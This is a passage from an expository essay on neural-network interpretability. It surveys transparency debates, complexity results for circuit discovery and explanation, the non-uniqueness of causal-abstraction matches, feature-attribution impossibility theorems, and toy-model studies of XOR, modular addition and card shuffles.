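But knowing everything about the institutions would not explain the model either. Investigators could have interviewed everyone involved with Pomerleau's Humvee without learning that its network steered by the grass beside the road. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers whether full transparency would restore accountability and examines four objections: publishing datasets may violate privacy, people may game an algorithm they can read, companies may lose their competitive edge, and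 disclosure achieves little when the algorithm is inherently opaque. Social critics and interpretability researchers are mostly answering different questions. Finding out who is responsible for a bad decision requires looking at the institutions, but that won't help anyone choose between a cognitivist and a connectionist reading of the network.

### Whether people are any more transparent

The computer scientist Pierre Baldi told Castelvecchi that scientists shouldn't worry too much about black boxes, since they trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about regulation in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate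 how transparent humans can be. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who similarly think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which does look weak, since someone with two equally unreliable witnesses can still reasonably want a better one.

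In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. When a technical detail makes a device malfunction, for instance, one needs an explanation of how the device works to find the defect. If a human driver swerved at a bridge, "I misjudged where the road was going" might be a good enough answer. The same answer about the Humvee would be true but would not help Pomerleau repair it. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

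Part of Zerilli and colleagues' argument still holds. Someone refused a bank loan may need only the kind of reason a human clerk would give, and it would be odd to demand an account of every weight. But Baldi's comparison leaves out a practical difference. An engineer can record every activation in a network, repeat the same input and change one weight at a time, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. It is reasonable to expect more explanation of a system that people can study so much more thoroughly, even if they have not yet learned to make full use of that access.

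### One black box as a model of another

Cognitive scientists sometimes train a network on a task such as recognising objects and then treat it as a model of the brain, which means using one poorly understood system to explain another. In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja blame the theories that researchers bring to networks, and deny that networks are black boxes by nature. The dominant theory in cognitive science explains thinking as computation over representations. Researchers who hold it ask which units perform which step and what they represent, and usually get no clear answer. The other option is to use the network as an engineering tool without a theory. Faries and Raja call this situation a "theory desert".

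One way to interpret an opaque network is to match its parts with parts of the brain. The philosopher Cameron Buckner holds that two kinds of node in image-recognition networks correspond to the simple and complex cells of the mammalian cortex. Faries and Raja reply that only the network's good performance supports such a match, and that researchers have to choose for themselves which aspect of the brain the network is modelling. There is also some reason for caution in a finding mentioned by Crook and Kästner that people rely more on shape than on texture to recognise objects, while networks trained on images tend to do the reverse.

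Faries and Raja's own remedy comes from ecological psychology, which James and Eleanor Gibson founded. According to this theory, perception picks up patterns that stay constant while colour, lighting and much else vary. One such pattern, called tau, indicates when an approaching object will arrive. Suppose an object of width s is at distance d and approaches at speed v. The angle it takes up in the visual field is roughly s/d, and this angle grows at a rate of sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time left before contact, so the observer doesn't need to know the object's size, distance or speed. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 10 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second takes up 0.02 radians and grows by 0.01 radians per second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. A ball twice as wide doubles both numbers and gives the same answer.

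Faries and Raja suggest training networks on data that contain the relevant pattern, such as tau. They argue that if the network is a model of a perceiver, it must be detecting that pattern. They admit that the "must" comes from the theory, and Pomerleau's network shows the danger of assuming it. His training images showed the road, but the network used the grass. They also concede that knowing a network detects tau would not tell anyone how its weights do so. They do make the testable prediction that the network's overall activity should vary in step with tau.

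Beckmann and colleagues explain why neural networks seem opaque more convincingly than they explain how to make them less so. Whether a network seems opaque depends partly on the concepts one expects an explanation to use, much as they claim about frameworks. A better concept may help researchers decide what to look for, but they still have to find it in the network.

Crook and Kästner are more optimistic about using networks to study the brain. They are responding to Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argued in 2021 that neuroscience faces a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding, but their argument also bears on the theory desert. They grant that complex models are harder to understand, but deny that such models must therefore contribute less to our understanding of the brain. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two predictors. He understands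 it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model has five predictors, each with its own multiplier, that closely track the five factors. She makes arithmetic mistakes and always forgets the fifth predictor, yet her predictions are better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, although she understands her model less well.

The example is rather easy for Alice because she already has a short formula and has trouble only with the sums. With a trained network, a computer does the sums perfectly, but the short formula is missing. Crook and Kästner recognise this and propose a procedure for finding one. Researchers train a network on a task that animals also face, compare its behaviour with what they know about animals, work out its internal structure, turn the findings into hypotheses about the brain, and test these on actual brains. Crook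 and Kästner consider working out the internal structure the most uncertain step.

Crook and Kästner know of one case in which this has begun to happen. Willeke and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, and found groups that respond to eye-like shapes, fur patterns and grids. They noticed a striking similarity between these neurons and units in InceptionV1, and suggested using networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to colour boundaries. The case supports Crook and Kästner's claim that prediction and understanding need not trade off. It also shows how much the claim depends on interpretability research, because the comparison was possible only after other researchers had worked out what individual units in InceptionV1 respond to.

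### What the metaphor still gets right

Someone who uses a chat assistant through a website is in much the same position as Ashby's engineer. They can type in text, read the replies and look for patterns, but they cannot inspect the model. They are worse off in one respect, because the company can replace the model at any time, and their earlier observations may not apply to the new one.

The metaphor still partly fits an expert who has the weights. Unlike Ashby's engineer, who has too little information, this expert has all of it but cannot summarise it. Ashby also considered very large systems, such as an economy. A full account of what an economy will do might require every detail, but someone may only need to know that it will return to its usual state. Experts have few such short statements about large networks, and accurate ones may not always exist.

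## Mathematical proofs about explaining networks

Even when a short, accurate statement about a network exists, it may take too long to find, and several incompatible statements may fit equally well. Researchers have proved theorems about both problems, which can occur separately. A network could have many conflicting explanations that are easy to find, or a single correct one that nobody can compute.

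### The difficulty of explaining one decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model that sort lists of on/off features into two classes. The first is a decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. The second is a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is zero or more. The third is a network with hidden layers of ReLUs. As an example, the researchers imagined a journal that uses such a model to accept or reject papers, and an author who wants to know why a paper was rejected.

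| Query | What the author asks | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Would changing at most k features get the paper accepted? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Do some k features or fewer guarantee rejection, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Do these particular features guarantee rejection? | P | P | coNP-complete |
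| Counting completions | With these features fixed, how many possible papers would the journal accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in "polynomial" time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. In NP, a "yes" may be hard to find but is easy to check once someone supplies the solution, and in coNP the same holds for a "no". Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if answers to other NP problems came free, and #P is about counting solutions. "Complete" means as hard as anything in the class. If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time method solves any problem in the table that isn't marked P. (To conclude that minimum sufficient reasons are harder for networks than for decision diagrams, one also has to assume that NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ.)

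Questions about a perceptron's decisions are easy to answer because its features contribute separately. To overturn a decision with the fewest changes, one flips the feature that supports it most, then the next, until the decision changes. In a network the features interact, and ReLUs can act as logic gates. For on/off inputs, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not", and the unit h2 in the exclusive-or network, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), computes "and". One can therefore build a network that encodes any logic puzzle, so that checking whether some input changes the network's verdict is equivalent to checking whether the puzzle has a solution. With 100 on/off features, there are about 10³⁰ inputs to try.

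The entry for checking a sufficient reason is perhaps the most discouraging, because even if someone gives the author a correct explanation of the rejection, there may be no quick way to confirm it.

These results fit the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, though they don't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret. They proved that the minimum change problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and the W(Maj) hierarchy of complexity classes never collapses. The result does not show that a small increase in depth, such as from 6 layers to 7, makes the problem harder.

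They don't present computing time as the right definition of interpretability, and it would be a strange one. A computer can quickly list the features that determine a perceptron's output even when there are 10,000 of them, but Søgaard's point about short-term memory would still apply to anyone reading the list.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Those queries concern a model's inputs. The main source on circuits inside a network is *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). It treats a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons and gives each query a local version, for one input or a known set of inputs, and a global version, for all possible inputs.

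| Query | What it asks for | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most k neurons that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | At most k neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | At most k neurons whose activations, copied from a run on another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
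| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | At least k neurons that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another | P | Open |

"Hard" here means at least as hard as any problem in the class. Assuming P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time method for every entry except those in the last row.

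The exclusive-or network shows the difference between locally and globally sufficient circuits. When at most one input is on, h2 is 0, so h1 is a sufficient circuit by itself. Someone who tested only those three cases would conclude that the network doesn't need h2, but with both inputs on, h1 alone gives 2 instead of 0. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global sufficiency partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the researchers' examples but not on others.

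With two hidden units there are only four subsets to try, but the 2,048 hidden units in one feedforward layer of the original transformer have 2²⁰⁴⁸ subsets, a number with 617 digits. Adolfi and colleagues prove that most of these queries stay hard for large networks even when depth and several other quantities are small. (The technical term is W[1]-hard, and the conclusion assumes that W[1]-hard problems have no method that stays efficient on large networks when those quantities are small.) For the sufficient-circuit, ablation, clamping and patching queries, no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

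An easier query that is still useful is to find a "quasi-minimal" sufficient circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron without which it fails. The circuit may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. Suppose a network with 1,000 neurons gives the right output, but gives the wrong one when all of them are removed. If one removes the neurons in a fixed order, the output must go from right to wrong at some step, and repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about ten tests.

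This helps to explain why existing methods partly work. A program by Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes components one at a time, leaving each out if the output barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues note that the program runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The search can miss a minimal circuit if, for example, three units add 1, 3 and −3 to an output that should be 1. Removing only the second gives −2 and removing only the third gives 4, so the search keeps both, although the first unit alone is enough.

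### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results elsewhere in computer science rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated proof, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, according to Aaronson (2026). For a million variables, ignoring constants, that lowers the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000.

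That is a big improvement, but it is still far from polynomial. The NP-hardness results above therefore stand, but any result that relied on the hypothesis for an exponential lower bound on the time needed for an explanation is no longer supported. The W[1] results are less secure than the NP-hardness results because they rest on an assumption that the hypothesis would have implied. The refutation removed one reason to believe that assumption but did not show it to be false.

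### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. To prove that minimum change is hard, Barceló and colleagues show how to turn a hard graph problem into a network. Training on photographs or text would not produce that network. The theorem means that no fast method works for every network, but one may still work for the networks people train. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve large formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the local circuit queries into such formulas and using those programs to solve them.

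They accept that trained networks might have some helpful structure, such as redundancy, but believe the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. This evidence is rather weak, since less crude methods might do well on the same networks. Looking only at realistic inputs does not obviously make the problem easier, since *Hard to Explain* (2024) concerns the hardness of interpretation under that restriction. But in at least one encouraging case, researchers described InceptionV1's curve detectors in a few sentences without needing the smallest possible circuit or solving any of the problems in the tables exactly.

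The hardness results are a good reason to doubt that an automatic method could find the smallest faithful circuit in every network, but a much weaker reason to think that a particular language model is beyond understanding. They also don't favour one framework over another, because a circuit that is hard to find may or may not contain symbols.

### Many weight settings for one function

The simplest failure of uniqueness concerns the weights. In the exclusive-or network, both hidden units have the same input weights, so swapping the units changes only the order of the biases and output weights:

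| | Biases | Output weights | Output with both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0, −1 | 1, −2 | 1·2 − 2·1 = 0 |
| Swapped | −1, 0 | −2, 1 | −2·1 + 1·2 = 0 |

The two lists of weights are different, but the output is the same because it is a sum, and its terms can be added in any order. A layer of n distinct hidden units can be arranged in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. Each order gives a different list of weights, but all of them compute the same function. Three units have 6 orders and ten have 3,628,800. For 2,048 units, the number of orders has nearly 5,900 digits.

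This enormous number of orderings is harmless, because every explanation remains true after a reordering once its labels are changed to match. If "h1 counts the inputs" was true before h1 and h2 were swapped, "h2 counts the inputs" is true afterward. The reordering is a nuisance only for someone comparing two separately trained networks, who has to work out which units correspond. The network with units g1 and g2 from the previous section is different, because no reordering turns it into the one with h1 and h2.

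### Matching any algorithm to any network

A more serious kind of non-uniqueness is that people can disagree about which algorithm a network carries out even when its weights are fixed. Many researchers try to settle this by *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input but replace some activations with those from another input. Forcing h1 from 1 to 2 in the first section was an interchange intervention, because h1 is 2 when both inputs are on. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

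Single neurons often don't correspond to a clear concept, so researchers usually re-encode a layer's activations before matching them to variables. This re-encoding, called an alignment map, has to be reversible so that researchers can change a variable, convert the result back to activations, and let the network continue. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map will do. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

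1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information.
3. From every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

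The matching covers interventions that use values which actual inputs can produce, the kind researchers run in practice.

To see how the proof works, suppose four sentences produce the values 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.94 somewhere in a layer, and the algorithm needs a variable that is "true" for the first and third. A flexible enough map can send 0.13 and 0.71 to "true" and the other two to "false", while a spare variable records which sentence it was. It could produce any other grouping just as easily. When an intervention creates a combination that no sentence produces, the map converts it into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map works as a lookup table, and the network contributes little beyond keeping its inputs distinct.

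The theorem does not apply to the exclusive-or network, which violates the second condition. Its hidden layer has the same activations, 1 and 0, whichever single input is on. No map can recover from them which input it was, so an algorithm that needs a variable for "x1 is on" at that layer does not fit. Such information loss rules out algorithms less often in large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely lose no information.

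The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which fail the fifth condition, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. One used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, for whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity to match this algorithm to the models. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps did well only once the model had learned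 the task.

In another experiment, small networks had to identify when two pairs both contained equal items or both contained unequal ones. With linear maps, the match to two of the algorithms got much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The match to a further algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every map. The theorem implies that a perfect match should exist there too if its conditions hold, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to find it.

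The successful maps also seem to have memorised a good deal. The map for the language model had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so such a test would have exposed at least some of the spurious matches.

One option is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust these because the maps' accuracy tracked the model's progress, but they say they cannot formally justify that trust. Some features also appear not to be linear, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. The same argument arose years earlier, and was never settled, among researchers deciding how powerful to make probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations.

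A cognitivist can't establish that a network contains a symbol for "the giver came second" merely by showing a map from the network to an algorithm with such a symbol, because the same map may exist for a network that has learned nothing. This weakens the case for symbols but gives no evidence against them, so it doesn't support connectionism.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. If so, a rock runs every program that such a machine can run, and having a mind can't consist in running the right program. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define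 A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this mapping groups the rock's states arbitrarily and matches only what the rock happened to do. He argued that a real implementation must also make the right transitions in situations that did not arise. He recognised that a rock with something like a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for simple automata without inputs, so he also required the automaton's states to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the physical system.

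Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim: over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. That may matter for a theory of consciousness, but it does little to explain a network, because people want to know what the network will do with other inputs.

Causal abstraction already includes most of what Chalmers asked for. Interventions test what would happen in other situations, and each variable has its own share of the re-encoded numbers. These conditions exclude the rock. They don't exclude the matches found by Sutter and colleagues, because the alignment map mixes all the neurons in a layer before dividing the result into shares, which allows arbitrary groupings again. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would be closer to Chalmers's separate parts,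 and this version generally gave the worst matches in the experiment with pairs. But it would also rule out any property that a network spreads across many neurons, and connectionists expect networks to work that way. The more promising restrictions are a limit on the map's complexity and a requirement that it work on inputs it was not fitted to. Neither guarantees a single answer, and experiments on small networks have found several explanations that pass the same tests.

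### One attribution, many models

Conversely, one explanation can fit networks that behave differently. Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. Both are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its (average) output on the baseline. Both are also *linear*, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

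Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties can make the scores useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a lender's model has one feature, income (x), scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. In one version, the output is x. In another, it is 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both versions output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness gives income a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in income raises the applicant's output in the first version and lowers it in the second.

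The general theorem assumes that the model could be any of a reasonably rich class of functions and that the baseline includes values away from the input. Then, for any two ways a model might behave near that input, there is a model that behaves the first way and another that behaves the second way, and both get the same score. No test based on the score alone can beat guessing on all such models. Even for very simple formulas with one variable, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

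This is also a worst-case result, but there is better evidence that this one applies to trained networks. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient (the output's rate of change at that point), sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For the lender, that means entering a slightly higher income. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

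*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the lender's second model, Integrated Gradients gives income a score of 1, while the gradient is −2. The score measures the applicant's advantage over the baseline, and the gradient measures the effect of earning slightly more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that the methods agree. This could help if it makes the network simpler, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are right.

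## Experiments on small networks where several explanations pass the tests

The theorem that any algorithm can be matched to any network depends on very flexible alignment maps, so stricter tests might rule out all but one explanation. An explanation is "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Small networks offer the fairest test of identifiability because researchers know the whole task, can try every input and, in the very smallest networks, can check every explanation of a given type.

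### Exclusive-or, searched exhaustively

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They searched in two directions for explanations made of logic gates, such as "and", "or" and "not".

One search looked for circuits first. The researchers listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran each part by itself, and kept the 85 that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they then looked for gates that matched each neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

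The other search started with the algorithm and looked for it in the network. To pass, the algorithm had to agree with the network in every interchange intervention. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both passed, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The number fell when a network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, presumably because it had fewer spare neurons. Large networks, which learn many tasks, may therefore have fewer explanations than their size suggests. But in a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

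These totals exaggerate the disagreement, though. An appendix gives detailed results for another network of the same size, and two of the algorithms that passed there are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Both formulas use the same neurons and give the same explanation, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. One neuron stands for "not both" in the first formula and "both" in the second, while another stands for "at least one" in the first and "none" in the second.

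Other interpretations differ only in cases that never occur. In one circuit of this network, let p and q be the values of the two neurons just before the output. One interpretation of the output neuron is "not p" and another is "q and not p", which differ only when p and q are both false.

| Inputs on | p | q | not p | q and not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
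| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only when p and q are both 0, and no input produces that combination. An experimenter could produce it by running the network with one input on and replacing q with its value from a run with both inputs on. This test would rule out at least one of the interpretations, but the circuit-first search did not include it. The algorithm-first search included interventions but still left some real disagreements, such as which of two neurons carries the information that at least one input is on.

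Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss a quite different explanation. Another is to make the causal tests stricter by requiring, as full causal abstraction does, that an explanation account for parts of the network it can currently ignore. A third is to trust an explanation only when several kinds of evidence support it, as biologists do. But there may be no set of tests that leaves just one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

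Finally, one could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. An explanation can meet this standard and still be wrong, as a study of a microprocessor illustrates. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions, and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would correctly predict the effect of removing it but misdescribe what it does, since the chip's designers built general-purpose parts that were not made for any particular game. Jonas and Kording could check their results against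 a known design, but researchers who study trained networks need some other way to catch this kind of mistake.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer performs this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the "clock" and found that similar networks use another method, the "pizza".

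Both methods begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers the steps are 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores each number as the coordinates of its point, which are the cosine and sine of the angle:

10 → (0.50, −0.87)

3 → (0.00, 1.00)

The clock method adds the angles. Here 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network only has coordinates to work with, but it can get the coordinates of the answer by multiplying:

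cosine: 0.50 × 0.00 − (−0.87) × 1.00 = 0.87

sine: (−0.87) × 0.00 + 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50

The pizza method takes the average of the two points instead, (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the answer. The sum 6 + 7 also equals 1, but its midpoint is on the opposite side, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network must compute which line the midpoint is on, which amounts to finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 15° and twice 195° both equal 30°. The network can double the angle without multiplying the inputs, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

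The two methods make different predictions about how strongly the network favours each candidate answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the outputs for the sum a + b are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so a pizza network's confidence should be much lower for 10 + 3, while a clock network's should be the same for both. Opposite numbers are the worst case for a pizza network because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

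Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. In a network whose attention they held constant, they isolated one at a time the circles on which it arranged the numbers. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle, which the pizza method handles poorly, may be closer together on another. A transformer with ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, behaved like a clock. Networks with intermediate amounts of attention resembled either the clock or the pizza, and some may have combined the two methods.

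These results are unusually clear, but they do not cover everything the networks learned. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the rest, some of which arranged them along a line, for future study.

### One algorithm behind the clock and the pizza

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues propose that the common solution is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us add on a 12-hour clock using only remainders. In the earlier example of 10 + 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0 when divided by 3, so the answer must leave 1 and is one of 1, 4, 7 and 10. When divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3. These add up to 5, which leaves 1, so the answer is also one of 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both sets, so it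 is the answer. Mathematicians call such sets cosets.

This works because 12 is 3 × 4, and it can't work for 59, which is prime. Suppose instead that a neuron's activation follows a wave around the circle. On a clock with 66 hours, a wave with 11 peaks has the same height at all hours that leave the same remainder on division by 6, so it picks out exact cosets. On a clock with 67 hours, the peaks don't line up exactly with the hours, so the wave is high at hours that are only nearly alike. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an "approximate coset". Waves with different numbers of peaks are high on different sets, and the right answer is the number where all of them are high. A number of different waves that grows with the logarithm of the number of hours is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others.

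The first layers of clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all contained these waves, and perfect waves could usually replace the neurons without reducing accuracy. When the number of hours was 66, all types of network tended to learn waves that gave exact cosets. Many neurons in the later layers of transformers required a more complicated formula.

The unification is convincing but incomplete. Both output formulas above contain cos(w(a + b − c)), and the correct answer stands out because the network adds up this term over several circles. McCracken and colleagues compare the general algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which a programmer can implement with a linked list or a queue. But their description leaves out the factor that makes the correct answer stand out less in a pizza network when the two input numbers are on opposite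 sides of the circle, so someone who wants to know where the network is likely to fail still needs to know which method it uses.

### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which is a set whose members combine in pairs to give a member of the same set. One member leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When several members are combined in a row, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

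The six ways of shuffling three cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another always amounts to a single shuffle. The order matters here. Swapping the cards in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 moves the card from place 1 to place 3. Doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

This group has cosets too. Sorting the shuffles by where they send the card from place 1 gives three cosets of two shuffles each. One can also describe the shuffles by matrices. If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone, and a 2 × 2 matrix expresses this. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their combination. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, in a sense unrelated to the one used so far.)

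In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. The researchers concluded that a network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate answer and adds up the diagonal of the result, a sum called the trace. With three cards, the trace is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and this method is the same as the clock.

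The researchers had good evidence for their explanation. The traces from just two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs. The researchers could also recover the matrix of the combined shuffle from the hidden layer, and removing the larger set from that layer raised the loss from almost zero to above the level of random guessing.

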